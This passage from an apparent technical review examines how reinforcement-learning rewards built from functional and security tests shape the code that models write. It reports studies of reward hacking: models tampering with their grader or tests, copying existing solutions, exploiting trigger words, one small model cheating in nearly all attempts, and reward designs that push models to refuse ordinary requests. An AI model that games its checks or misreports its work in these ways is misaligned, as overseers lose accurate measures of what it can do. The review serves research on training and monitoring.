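|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure, pass | 4 | 1 | +0.38 | +1.51 |
| Secure, pass | 3 | 1 | +0.38 | +1.13 |
| Secure, too strict | 1 | 0 | −2.65 | −2.65 |

The four insecure attempts have a total advantage of +1.51 and the four secure ones −1.51, so the update from this group favors insecure code, although no test checks for security. GRPO also applies one advantage to a whole attempt, so the −2.65 penalizes everything in the failed program, including the decision to check the name at all. Without the division by the standard deviation, the totals would be +0.5 and −0.5, and the update would still favor insecure code.

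This group is hypothetical, and its totals only roughly indicate how much the model would change. A single group also proves little about the long run, since a typing error that made an insecure attempt fail would have reversed the totals. Such accidents cancel out over many groups, so training keeps pushing the model toward insecure code only if secure attempts fail more often than insecure ones.

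### When do secure attempts fail more often?

Three quantities determine the answer in a simple model. Let f be the share of programs that fail because of ordinary bugs, and assume that it is the same for secure and insecure code. Let d be the detection fraction, here the share of otherwise working insecure programs that the tests reject because of the flaw. Let e be the share of otherwise working secure programs that the tests reject because of their protection, as in the example with the space. Then

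- secure programs pass at a rate of (1 − f)(1 − e),
- insecure programs pass at a rate of (1 − f)(1 − d),
- and the difference is (1 − f)(d − e).

The reward favors secure code if d is larger than e, and insecure code if e is larger than d. If both are zero, it favors neither. In the example, f and d are zero and e is 1/4, so insecure programs pass 25 percentage points more often.

Functional tests detect few of the vulnerabilities in the security benchmarks, so even a small e could matter there. Tests that require details of the reference patch, such as a particular type of error, can raise e. Secure code may also contain more ordinary bugs because it is longer. In SusVibes, stronger security instructions lowered functional success, which fits this explanation.

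However, more secure code need not fail functional tests more often. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents reports of successful attacks on their code and let them revise it up to five times. On SusVibes, this raised the functional pass rates of all four models by 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points, averaged over three agent programs. The extra rounds may also have helped the agents fix ordinary bugs, so these results don't rule out a tradeoff between security and functionality.

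A careful attempt may also be both more functional and more secure, in which case a functional reward would promote security without testing for it. Developers could check this in their own training runs by running hidden security tests on every attempt and comparing how often secure and insecure programs pass the functional tests.

### Indifference, selection and exploitation

Training can treat an undetected flaw in three ways, which have different consequences.

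In the first case, indifference, the reward neither punishes nor favors the flaw, so the model keeps whatever habits it had. This becomes more common as agents improve at the visible task. In the experiment with attack reports, GPT-5.4 in the agent program OpenCode passed the functional check in 93.01% of SusVibes tasks but the security check in only 28.49%. If an agent passed the tests 93% of the time on every task, and its attempts were independent, every attempt would pass in 56% of groups of eight. The agent would learn nothing from those groups, although most of its programs might be insecure.

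Training can change a flawed coding habit that the tests cannot detect, even if the habit doesn't affect the reward. The model uses the same parameters for every task, so an update from one task can change how it writes code for another.

The second effect is selection. Training removes attempts that fail the tests, and flawed programs that pass take over part of their share. In the example with eight attempts, suppose training eliminates the version that rejects spaces and increases the two passing kinds in proportion. There are then three secure programs for every four insecure ones, so the insecure share rises from 50% to 57% even though the model has learned no new flaw. All attempts now pass, so the reward has no further effect and would not bring the share back to 50%.

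The third is learned exploitation, in which the model changes its behavior to obtain rewards it hasn't earned. Researchers usually call this reward hacking. Its signs are a growing share of false accepts during training and tricks that the original model rarely or never used. It is the most dangerous of the three because better optimization makes it worse.

### An experiment with weak and strong tests

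In July 2026, Zhang published an experiment that helps separate these effects. It used exercises from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about a hundred tests per exercise. Zhang trained copies of the same model with GRPO on the same 250 exercises, using the original tests to determine the reward for some copies and only the additional tests for the others. Everything else was identical, so any systematic difference between the copies should come from the tests.

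The main model, Qwen2.5-Coder, had 1.5 billion parameters. Zhang trained it for 400 steps, with eight attempts per exercise in each group, and repeated both versions five times. Zhang also trained two other models, with about 1 and 1.3 billion parameters, in the same way. Zhang registered the main comparison and the criteria for judging it before collecting the data.

During training, the models received 8.37 percentage points more reward with the weaker tests than with the stronger ones. This apparent advantage disappeared on 292 exercises that the models had not trained on, scored with additional tests. There, the copies trained with the stronger tests were ahead by 0.20 points, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The weaker tests had therefore inflated the model's scores on its training tasks without measurably harming its ability elsewhere.

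Zhang then used written rules to review all 2,821 programs from the main model that the weaker, original tests had rewarded but the additional tests rejected. Zhang classified 47.57% of them as incorrect. For most of the others, the additional tests were at fault, for example because they rejected correct code or used inputs that the exercise did not allow. The shares of incorrect programs for the other two models were 45.37% and 62.78%, though the 62.78% figure received the least checking.

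In about 12% of the main model's groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the additional tests. All the positive advantage in those groups went to programs that the stronger test suite would have rejected.

Even so, the model did not seem to learn to seek out these rewards. In the first quarter of training, 14.5% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the additional ones, compared with 15.2% in the last quarter, a change small enough to be chance. Zhang also sampled the models before training. For 9 of 11 persistent sources of false rewards, the typical wrong answer made up at least as large a share of the accepted errors before training as after. On the largest source, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one trick.

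These findings fit selection better than learned exploitation. The false accepts were also predictable from samples taken before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. On exercises with at least one such program, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training were false accepts, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the tests of the worst 18 exercises would have removed about half of the false accepts.

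Zhang ran the two smaller models for 800 steps to see whether exploitation would appear later. The false accepts still did not grow. This is fairly strong evidence for one model, but for the other, the experiment would have missed a rise of four percentage points about 63% of the time.

### Why the result is little comfort for security

Both sets of tests in Zhang's experiment measured whether short functions gave the right answers. Neither measured security, so a model's code could have become less secure in both versions without affecting the comparison. The exercises also offer few opportunities for attack, since most do not involve users, files or permissions.

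The comparison had limited ability to detect harm, even for ordinary errors, because training improved the models by only about two points overall on the new exercises. The experiment ruled out a difference larger than 0.75 points with 95% confidence, but a difference of that size would still be more than a third of the improvement.

A constant rate of false accepts is also less reassuring for security than for ordinary bugs, because most of the working code that recent agents write for the larger tasks in the security benchmarks is insecure. If rewarding agents for passing functional tests doesn't change that, training produces agents that complete more tasks but make the same security mistakes.

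The kind of flaw may also matter. A wrong answer to one MBPP exercise is seldom useful in another, so the model can't turn it into a general strategy, whereas leaving out a security check can be the same shortcut in thousands of tasks. Zhang's exercises could not test whether training spreads this habit. Larger models may also be better at recognizing shortcuts that work across tasks.

### Why random errors do less harm

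Some researchers have found that training tolerates many grading errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP while deliberately corrupting its rewards. With a chosen probability p, they reversed all the test results in a group, turning passes into failures and failures into passes. They made a new random draw each time an exercise was repeated.

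At reward error rates of up to 20%, the model's average final score was within 1 percentage point of its score with correct rewards. At 30%, it was about 2 points lower than with correct rewards. These averages are uncertain, and the 95% interval at 20% included a loss of up to 2.9 points. Performance fell substantially at error rates of 40% and above.

The formula for the advantage explains this tolerance. Reversing every reward in a group also reverses every advantage, from A to −A. The average advantage is therefore

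(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

When 20% of test results are wrong, the average training signal keeps 60% of its strength and still points in the right direction. At 50%, the signal disappears. The pattern of errors matters too. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of individual test results, the model's final score fell by about 3 points, though they ran this version only twice.

Plesner and colleagues state that their experiments do not model persistent blind spots. A test suite that never detects path traversal has such a blind spot, so this tolerance may not extend to it.

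According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), whether a noisy reward can teach the right behavior depends on the share of right attempts it accepts minus the share of wrong attempts it accepts. If the difference is positive, the reward's errors mostly slow training. If it is zero or negative, more training brings no improvement or makes the model worse. When a functional suite is used to check security, this difference is the (1 − f)(d − e) from the model above. A suite can therefore be an excellent guide to functionality but a useless or harmful guide to security.

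### Systematic errors can stall or ruin training

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied grading errors that a model can learn to trigger. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, and changed the grading program to accept any answer containing a certain word.

When the word "Certainly" triggered the reward, the models learned to begin their answers with it. Their arithmetic was still mostly correct, but they stopped improving too early because nearly every answer already earned the reward. When the word was "python", they learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented result. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy in the second case ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under correct grading.

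To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues used the correct grading program to calculate whether answers containing a pattern scored above or below average before training. They call this the pattern's conditional advantage. They then repeated the experiment with many three-part phrases instead of single words.

| | Pattern common before training | Pattern rare before training |
|---|---|---|
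| Mostly in better answers | Spreads, and progress stalls | Often spreads, and progress stalls |
| Mostly in worse answers | Spreads, and accuracy collapses | Usually fades, with little effect |

The grader's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well the trained model performed. Egashira and colleagues compared a grading program that accepted answers slightly above or below the right one with a stricter version that accepted errors in only one direction. The stricter grader made fewer mistakes at the start, but the model trained with it ended up worse, apparently because the reward pushed every answer to the same side.

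If the same pattern holds for code, omitting a security check could be one of the flaws that persist through training. Models often leave these checks out, and the programs usually still work, so the functional part of the reward would not train the habit away. This is an extrapolation from arithmetic, and Egashira and colleagues name code generation as a next step.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that how often an error occurs matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce it. They class the false accepts in Zhang's study as errors a model can't exploit, which reconciles their small effect with the collapses elsewhere. However, the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

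### When a model can influence its own grading

Small models can learn to cheat if their environment lets them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which models could alter the program that graded them. Two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. In another version, six models first learned from a set of examples, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six then began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed.

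In a similar experiment by Wu and Tang, also covered in the survey, the small model Phi-4-mini eventually cheated in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Its first attempts at cheating failed, and it went back to legitimate work for a while before it learned to cheat successfully. It was most likely to return to cheating when legitimate work rarely earned rewards. A period without visible cheating is therefore weak evidence that a model will not cheat later.

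Coding agents have more opportunities to take shortcuts than Zhang's models did, because they can run commands, inspect a project's files and sometimes use the internet. Du and colleagues report shortcuts that gave agents access to grading information. In response, the researchers restricted the network, hid the project's history during the attempt, and prepared the test software in advance.

*The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team's June 2026 report, has the most detailed figures on such behavior in software tasks. After the team removed known leaks from the training environment, attempts in which the agent tampered with tests or the grading program passed less often than average. The agent found an existing solution in only 4.32% of attempts, but 72.34% of those passed, compared with 59.99% of all attempts.

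The team used two countermeasures. First, to filter out bad tasks, an AI agent examined each task's request and tests and flagged tasks that were unclear or whose tests did not match the request. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two benchmarks and left a third about the same. Second, a monitor inspected everything the agent being trained did during an attempt and reduced its reward if it used a known shortcut. After each stage of training, another AI agent looked for new shortcuts, and the team added the recurring ones to the monitor.

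The results below are averages over three software benchmarks.

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Used a monitored shortcut, whether or not the patch passed | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed with a monitored shortcut ("hacked resolved") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without one ("clean resolved") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, total of the two rows above | 68.79% | 61.09% |

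The model trained without the monitor had a pass rate almost eight percentage points higher than the model trained with it. When passes that used a shortcut are excluded, its pass rate was 20 points lower, so a developer who looked only at the original pass rate would have chosen the wrong model.

The report's introduction attributes this improvement to both the task filter and the monitor, but the detailed comparison is between training with and without the monitor. The same monitor also determined which passes counted as clean, so some of the improvement could come from shortcuts it did not recognize. An independent review of the "clean" attempts would be a stronger test. Still, the clean rate rose so much that the model probably solved more tasks without shortcuts.

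This kind of monitoring does not address vulnerabilities in the submitted code. If an agent works honestly but writes the insecure `read_upload`, it has used no forbidden shortcut. The monitor would not flag the attempt, and the agent would receive the full reward for passing the tests.

Learned reward hacking may also have consequences beyond the training tasks. Zhang cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which a model that learned to cheat on its rewards then showed much broader misalignment.

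### Does every fixed reward eventually fail?

The Qwen Team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". Its training run supports part of this claim. Without the monitor, the pass rate stayed high late in training while the clean rate dropped sharply. Rajan's audit is also consistent with the claim, because a stronger model that was told to cheat could defeat the same tests on many more tasks than a weaker one could.

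However, the Qwen Team did not test the general claim directly. That would require training increasingly capable models against a fixed reward and comparing them with models whose monitor the team keeps updating. The reported experiment compares an updated monitor with no monitor, so it doesn't show how long a fixed monitor would have worked.

A reward can stop being "effective" in two ways. It can become misleading because the model has learned to exploit it, or uninformative because the model passes every time, which makes all the advantages zero. The second problem happens even when the reward is perfect and the model solves every task honestly. Harder tasks would make the reward informative again without changing the grading rules.

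*The Verification Horizon* also appeals to Rice's theorem, which is related to Turing's result about programs that never stop. Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behavior has some property of interest. Like Howden's theorem about test sets, it does not rule out a reliable check for a particular task.

For some tasks, a complete check exists, such as running all 16 possible calls of `may_read` and confirming that it uses no other inputs. If the agent can't interfere with the grading, it can't pass that check with a wrong function, however capable it becomes. Gupta and Joshi mention a similar limit for mathematical proofs. A proof checker can establish that a proof supports the formal statement, but that statement may not match what people meant.

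The Qwen Team's claim is therefore most convincing for rewards that check only part of what the user wants, as most test suites for real software do. Such a reward can fail even if the model doesn't become more capable, because a weak model could also write the insecure `read_upload` and pass.

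## Does adding security tests to the reward solve the problem?

Adding security tests to the reward can work well against the flaws those tests target. In one large comparison, automatically written security tests rejected nearly all the vulnerable programs and accepted nearly all the secure ones. But a program with a flaw that nobody wrote a test for gets the full reward, and much of the working code that trained agents wrote for real projects was still insecure.

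Researchers have tried basing the security part of the reward on security tests, a static analyzer, or a language model trained to recognize vulnerable code. They also have to decide how to combine the security result with the functional result.

### Adding the scores or requiring both

The strictest rule gives a reward of 1 if a program passes both the functional suite and the security suite, and 0 otherwise. A working program with a vulnerability that the security tests detect therefore gets the same reward as a program that doesn't run.

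Another option is to add the two results together. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, use this formula:

R = 0.6 × functional score + 0.4 × security score

The functional score is 0.2 if the program is valid Python, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests it passes. The security score comes from Bandit, a static analyzer for Python, and is 1 if Bandit finds nothing.

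Suppose the task is a calculator like the one in BaxBench, with ten tests. The easy but insecure solution runs the user's text with Python's `eval`, which Bandit flags. Assume the warning lowers the security score to 0.7.

| Attempt | Functional score | Security score | Weighted sum | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, passes all ten tests | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Uses `eval`, passes all ten tests | 1 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0 |
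| Secure, passes four tests | 0.76 | 1 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Not valid Python | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |

With the weighted sum, the `eval` version scores higher than the secure version that still has bugs. If no attempt in a group is both secure and correct, the `eval` version gets the largest advantage, and training makes it more likely. A program that is both would still score highest, so training may eventually favor it, but only if the model sometimes writes one.

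A heavier penalty for `eval` would reverse the order of the two middle rows. It would not change the last row, where a program that does nothing gets a reward of 0.40 because it is harmless. This happened in the pilot experiment, which tested four versions of a small model on 20 problems each. Three versions passed no tests and still had an average reward of 0.40. Bandit found nothing in any of the programs, so the penalty never applied, and the pilot provides no evidence about whether the penalty discourages insecure code.

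### How AuraForge writes attacks as tests

Requiring both suites to pass avoids these problems, but every task then needs a security suite, and most projects have few security tests. Wang and colleagues built AuraForge to write these tests automatically. It starts from a real vulnerability that developers have fixed. As in SusVibes, it removes the affected feature from the project and asks an agent to write it again. A separate process produces the security tests.

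1. An AI agent reads the public reports about the vulnerability, without access to the project's code. It writes down the harmful effect to prevent, the ways an attacker could cause it, and any differences between correct programs that the tests should ignore. It does not list defenses, because naming one would steer the tests toward it.
2. A second agent works inside the project and writes tests for each attack. The tests check whether the attack had its effect, however the program stopped it.
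3. AuraForge runs the suite on the vulnerable and repaired versions in fresh environments. It keeps the suite only if both runs finish without technical errors and at least one test fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the repaired one.

If the second agent can't write a reliable suite, AuraForge drops the task. The resulting collection, AuraGym, has 679 tasks from 344 projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and covers 177 CWE categories. The tasks average 8.6 security tests each, compared with 2.9 in the tasks that have human-written ones.

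For `read_upload`, such a suite might send `../settings.ini`, `../../settings.ini` and an absolute path, and check that none of them returns text from outside the folder. It would catch the faulty repair that deletes only the first `../`, and it would accept a secure program no matter which error the program raised.

### Fewer secure programs rejected

The validation step uses only two programs, so Wang and colleagues also compared the synthesized suites with human-written ones on 2,450 solutions by two AI models. All the solutions had passed the functional tests. The synthesized suites rejected 98.6% of the vulnerable solutions and the human-written suites rejected 98.3%. But the human-written suites also rejected 16.7% of the secure solutions, compared with 2.8% for the synthesized ones.

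The researchers examined every wrong verdict and grouped them by cause.

| Error | Human-written | Synthesized |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects secure code: demands a detail of the official fix | 68 | 4 |
| Rejects secure code: requires protection against a different weakness | 9 | 5 |
| Rejects secure code: other causes | 29 | 9 |
| Accepts vulnerable code: tries only one input or route | 23 | 11 |
| Accepts vulnerable code: the check cannot observe the flaw | 7 | 14 |

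One task involved markdownify, a library that converts web pages to plain text with simple formatting. The library turned a heading tag such as `<h3>` into a line with three `#` characters, so an attacker could write `<h2000000000>` and make the program run out of memory. The official fix treated every level above six as six, and the human-written test required that behavior. Four agent solutions treated such tags as ordinary text, which also stops the attack, but the test rejected them all. The synthesized tests checked that the output stayed short and accepted all four.

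The error-monitoring service Sentry is an example of the opposite mistake. When someone logs in through a company's identity system, Sentry may offer to link that login to an existing account. The human-written test tried to confirm the link while logged out and checked that Sentry refused. Four solutions passed this test but checked only that somebody was logged in, so any other user could take over the account. The synthesized suite also tried the attack while logged in as a different user, and it rejected all four solutions.

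When the synthesized suites themselves missed a flaw, it was often because they had replaced part of the system with a fake. For example, a test with a fake web client that never follows redirects can't detect a flaw that appears when the program follows a redirect to another address. Nine of the 14 misses caused by fakes came from a single project that relies on external services.

For training, the main benefit of the synthesized suites is probably their lower rate of false rejects. How strongly a reward favors secure code depends on the share of vulnerable programs it rejects minus the share of secure ones it rejects (d − e in the earlier model). From these figures, the difference is roughly 0.82 for the human-written suites and 0.96 for the synthesized ones. A more serious problem, which the averages don't show, is that the human-written suites rejected every secure solution in 33 of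 the 183 tasks that had at least one, so no secure attempt at those tasks could have earned a reward. The synthesized suites did this in only four tasks.

### What the 98.6% leaves out

To calculate how many vulnerable programs a suite catches, researchers need to know which programs are vulnerable. For 2,271 of the 2,450 solutions (93%), Wang and colleagues relied on the suites' own results, counting a solution as secure if it passed both suites and vulnerable if it failed both. For the other 179, on which the suites disagreed, an AI model wrote and ran its own attack. The researchers checked 33 of the model's classifications by hand and overturned two.

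A flaw that both suites missed is therefore not counted. Both suites passed the same 511 solutions. If a tenth of these were vulnerable, the synthesized suites' rate would fall from 98.6% to about 96%, and if all were, it would fall to 77%.

A standard method estimates how many flaws two detectors both missed from how often each missed what the other caught. The human-written suites missed 1.7% of the vulnerable solutions that the synthesized suites caught, and the synthesized suites missed 25 that the human-written suites caught. If the two kinds of suite missed vulnerable solutions independently, the expected number missed by both is less than one.

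But the two kinds of suite are unlikely to be independent, because both test for the same published vulnerability and must accept the same official fix, even if that fix is as incomplete as the first plexus-utils fix.

Even a correct label covers only one vulnerability. In a task about path traversal, a solution counts as secure if it keeps attackers out of other folders, even if it also lets them run commands on the server. The 98.6% detection rate therefore applies to vulnerabilities chosen in advance, not to all the flaws an agent might introduce.

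Within that scope, the improvement is still large. By the study's labels, 74% of the solutions that passed the functional tests had the targeted vulnerability, compared with about 4% of those that also passed the synthesized security suite. The synthesized suites missed none of the 323 vulnerable solutions involving injection or cross-site scripting, but missed eight of the 189 involving path traversal or links to other files, where an attack's success can depend on its exact form.

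Agents can also pass both suites by copying the repaired code. Wang and colleagues checked 5,174 runs on SusVibes in which agents had access to the project's history and the internet. In 16% of them, the agent found the original implementation, despite instructions not to. AuraForge therefore removes the history and leftover copies from its training environments and blocks common download commands.

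### Fine-tuning on solutions that pass both suites

Wang and colleagues used AuraGym's security tests to help select training examples. They collected solutions by a larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, kept those that passed both suites, and trained Qwen3.5-4B to imitate the recorded work. They have not yet used AuraGym for reinforcement learning, in which the smaller model would be rewarded for its own attempts.

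The table shows the results on the 186 SusVibes tasks.

| Model | Functional | Functional and secure | Secure share of functional solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.9% | 2.1% | about 16% |
| Trained with human-written tests | 22.0% | 4.8% | 22% |
| Trained with synthesized tests | 28.0% | 5.9% | 21% |

The rate of functional and secure solutions almost tripled with the synthesized tests, mostly because the model completed more tasks. It produced 11 secure solutions, up from four, but would have produced eight or nine even if the secure share of working solutions had stayed at 16%. Working but insecure solutions also rose, from about 20 to 41, so a company that deployed every working solution would have about twice as many vulnerable features as before.

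The secure share was nearly the same with both kinds of test, and one more or one fewer secure solution would change it by about two percentage points. On 82 JavaScript and TypeScript tasks, it was 23% with the synthesized tests (seven secure solutions) and 19% with the human-written ones (five). The synthesized collection also has 679 tasks, compared with 431 in the human-written one, so its better overall results may come from more examples rather than better tests. Isolating the effect of the security tests would also require training a copy of the model on solutions selected only by functional tests.

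A related experiment suggests that training on secure examples alone may not be enough. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, trained the larger Qwen 3.5 35B on solutions that had passed both suites. On 100 new tasks in existing projects, the share of its solutions that worked rose from 58.3% to 62.0%, but the share that both worked and were secure fell from 13.3% to 9.3%. They suggest that the model learned to imitate the working features without learning to look for risks. The decline is only about four tasks, however. On 420 tasks that involved building web applications from scratch, the same training raised the share of secure solutions from 18.5% to 27.9%.

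### Reinforcement learning with both suites

The SecureVibe project also tried reinforcement learning. Before this stage, the model learned from a mix of examples, some of which showed how to identify likely vulnerabilities and write security tests. It then attempted new tasks and received the following rewards.

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No patch | −1 |
| The patch can't be applied | −0.75 |
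| Fails the functional suite | −0.5 |
| Passes only the functional suite | 0.5 |
| Passes both suites | 1 |

This scheme gives the model partial credit for working code, which helps when full success is rare. On the tasks in existing projects, only about 15% of attempts earned a reward of 1.

The partial credit can reinforce insecure code when no attempt in a group is secure. Suppose that four of eight attempts work but are insecure, and the other four fail the functional suite. The average reward is zero and each of the four working programs gets an advantage of +1, so the update makes insecure code more likely. Requiring a program to pass both suites for any reward would avoid this, but all eight attempts would then get zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

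*SecureVibe* lets a model learn even from groups of attempts that all fail. A copy of the model acts as a teacher and is given security hints, including inputs that would trigger the flaw. Training then moves the model's word choices toward the better-informed teacher's. Hints that named only the category of weakness barely helped.

### Rewards from analyzers and learned judges

Writing attacks for every task takes a lot of work, so some researchers use a model to judge the code without running it. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decide whether a program contains a given type of weakness. Across four benchmarks, it caught 81% of the vulnerable programs on average, and about 59% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable. The researchers then used its judgments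 to reward other models on 24,000 programming requests designed to elicit 24 types of weakness.

These requests had no unit tests. As a substitute for functionality, the reward compares each program with the answer that the model gave before training. It favors a similar length and a similar structure:

r = format + vulnerability + length + vulnerability × length × (1 + similarity)

The reward includes a format term, which is 1 for correctly marked code, and a vulnerability term, which is 2 if the judge finds no weakness and 0 otherwise. The length term is 1 for a program similar in length to the original answer and −2 for one that is far too short. A program with a similar length and 80% similar structure earns 7.6 if the judge finds no weakness, but only 2 if it finds one. An empty program earns −3, which removes the incentive to avoid weaknesses by writing nothing. But if the original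 answer was wrong, the reward still favors programs close to it.

The researchers report a relative improvement of about 10% in a measure that combines security and functionality. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, the measure rose from 32.5% to 35.8%, averaged over two benchmarks. On CWEval alone, it rose only from 32.9% to 34.3%.

In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) used a static analyzer instead. They first taught a model to reason through written security rules, then rewarded it if Amazon's CodeGuru analyzer found no serious problem in its Python code. The model could exploit this by writing no code, since an empty answer contains no vulnerability. They therefore changed the reward to 1 for code that the analyzer accepts, 0.8 for a refusal, and 0 for vulnerable code.

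Liu and colleagues wanted the model to refuse requests for malicious programs, but the 0.8 reward for refusing also gives it an incentive to refuse ordinary requests. If the analyzer accepts a share p of the model's programs for some task, the average reward for writing code is p, so refusing gets a higher reward whenever p is below 80%. To counter this, they included harmless security questions in the training, with no reward for refusing, and they report that unnecessary refusals decreased overall.

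### When the reward rises and security doesn't

Training against an imperfect judge can also lead to reward hacking. Le and colleagues, whose attack reports helped agents repair their code, tested this by training two small models with different security rewards. Half of each reward came from unit tests and half from the security check. They then tested the models on 164 new tasks, with security tests that had not been part of any reward.

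| Source of the security reward | Functional and secure, 3-billion model | Functional and secure, 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Learned score | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Static analyzer | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Static analyzer and learned score | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| Attacks run on the program | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| Attacks and static analyzer | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| Attacks and learned score | 52.0% | 77.3% |

The reward rose during training in every version. When the reward used only the learned score or only the static analyzer, the smaller model's results on the new tasks eventually fell while its reward kept rising. Adding real attacks to either check helped, but combining the two checks did not.

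For the attack-based reward, another model wrote a fixed set of attacks for each task before training. Simple rules then checked the results of the attacks for signs of harm, such as a secret in the output. The security reward was 0 if a rule detected harm and 1 otherwise, even if no attack had worked properly. This avoids penalizing secure code by mistake, but it also gives insecure code the full security reward if the attacks miss its flaws. Le and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the same attacks may teach a model to resist only those. They also designed the attack system that performed best, so independent replication would be valuable.

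### Does the training carry over to other flaws?

If training on some vulnerabilities taught a model to avoid others, the gaps in a security suite would matter less. Most of these experiments can't show whether this happens. Le and colleagues drew their new tasks from the same collection as their training tasks. Wu and colleagues told their judge which weakness to look for, so other flaws in the same program did not affect its verdict, and their main results combine all types of weakness. Liu and colleagues built their training requests from code that an analyzer had flagged as vulnerable, which excludes flaws that no analyzer rule covers.

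*Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) reports better results on unfamiliar weaknesses from having a model learn from its own errors. It trained models on 110 types of weakness and tested them on 40 well-known types. Since it used all 40, many were probably among the 110, so the lower number of vulnerabilities is weak evidence of transfer to unfamiliar types. *SecPI* (2026) describes a cleaner design, in which a model trains only on injection flaws and is tested only on memory flaws, or the reverse. It excludes any training problem that involves both kinds.

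*SecureVibe* has the most direct evidence for a reward based on both suites. It separately reports results for tasks with types of weakness absent from the training data. The table shows how many of the working solutions were secure.

| Model | 78 SusVibes tasks | 140 BaxBench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6 of 16 (38%) | 15 of 44 (34%) |
| After learning from examples | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
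| After reinforcement learning | 12 of 26 (46%) | 25 of 55 (45%) |
| After training with hints | 15 of 30 (50%) | 19 of 56 (34%) |

Some of the training seems to carry over. The secure share and the number of working solutions rose on both benchmarks after reinforcement learning. But the numbers are small, and on SusVibes the researchers report a statistically significant gain in secure solutions only for the version with hints. At least half of the working solutions in every row were still insecure.

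"Absent" also means only that the exact catalogue number did not appear in training. One of the three new types in BaxBench is the upload of dangerous files, which the researchers describe as similar to path traversal, a type that was in the training data. Success on a type similar to one in training is weaker evidence about a very different flaw, such as a timing leak.

The researchers also examined 166 working solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol to see which habits correlated with secure code. Adding a protection against the specific vulnerability being tested correlated with passing the security tests at 0.47. The correlation for adding any security protection at all was −0.12, which is compatible with no relationship. Harder tasks may have prompted more protections, so this does not show that general caution is useless. But if an agent has learned to check every file path, that habit does not help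 when the missing protection is a rule about who may read the file.

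## Which other checks can establish more than example tests?

A security test shows whether one attack works. Other methods start from the requirement that every successful attack would violate. For `read_upload`, that requirement might read as follows.

> For every name and every file system state, if `read_upload(name)` returns bytes, they are the contents of a file inside the uploads folder.

Some methods search for a name that breaks this rule, and others try to prove that no such name exists. A sandbox can also block the forbidden read while the program runs, even if nobody has found the flaw.

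### Property-based testing

In property-based testing, a programmer writes a rule and a generator, which is code that produces random inputs. The tool checks the rule on each input. The test below builds names from parts of paths. As before, a setup step puts a marker in the settings file.

```python
PARTS = ["..", ".", "report.txt", "settings.ini"]

def test_random_names():
    for _ in range(1000):
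        name = "/".join(random.choices(PARTS, k=3))
        try:
            result = read_upload(name)
        except OSError:
            continue
        assert b"marker-48151" not in result
```

The generator can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 names. Two of them, `.././settings.ini` and `./../settings.ini`, expose the original insecure version. Only `../../settings.ini` exposes the faulty repair that deletes the first `../`. A test of a hundred random names would miss the original flaw about 4% of the time and the faulty repair about 21% of the time. With a thousand names, the chance of missing the faulty repair falls to about one in seven million.

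The choice of generator matters far more than the number of names. Random characters would almost never form a path to a real file. The generator above never produces a name that begins with a slash, so a repair that only rejects names containing `..` would pass the test on all 64 names and still return `/etc/passwd`.

A clean result therefore shows only that the code passed on the names the generator produced, and gives a statistical bound on how often it would fail on other names from the same generator. The test takes a fraction of a second, which is fast enough for a training reward. Writing a correct property and a good generator for every task takes more work than running the test.

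### Fuzzing with a memory-error detector

Fuzzers need less preparation because they can treat crashes and memory errors as test failures. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, makes random changes to sample inputs and favors changes that reach new code. Testers often combine it with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops the program when it reads or writes memory it shouldn't.

In *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2022) ran four fuzzers on 141,278 mutants of seven programs to measure how many they could kill. The best fuzzer, AFL++, reached the changed code in 30.9% of the mutants and killed 28.3% of those, or 8.8% of all mutants. In a second experiment with AddressSanitizer, it killed 34.2% of the mutants it reached and 9.1% of the total.

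Some of the mutants were equivalent to the original program, so no fuzzer could have killed them. Earlier studies found that 10% to 23% of mutants are equivalent, but even excluding 23% would raise the share killed only from 8.8% to about 11%. Many of the other survivors changed what the program did without crashing it. Longer runs helped little. Görz and colleagues ran each fuzzer for 24 hours on each of 690 mutants that had survived even though the fuzzers had reached the changed code, and killed only three.

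A clean run therefore means no generated input caused a crash or a detectable memory error. It is weak evidence about other flaws, including the path traversal in `read_upload`.

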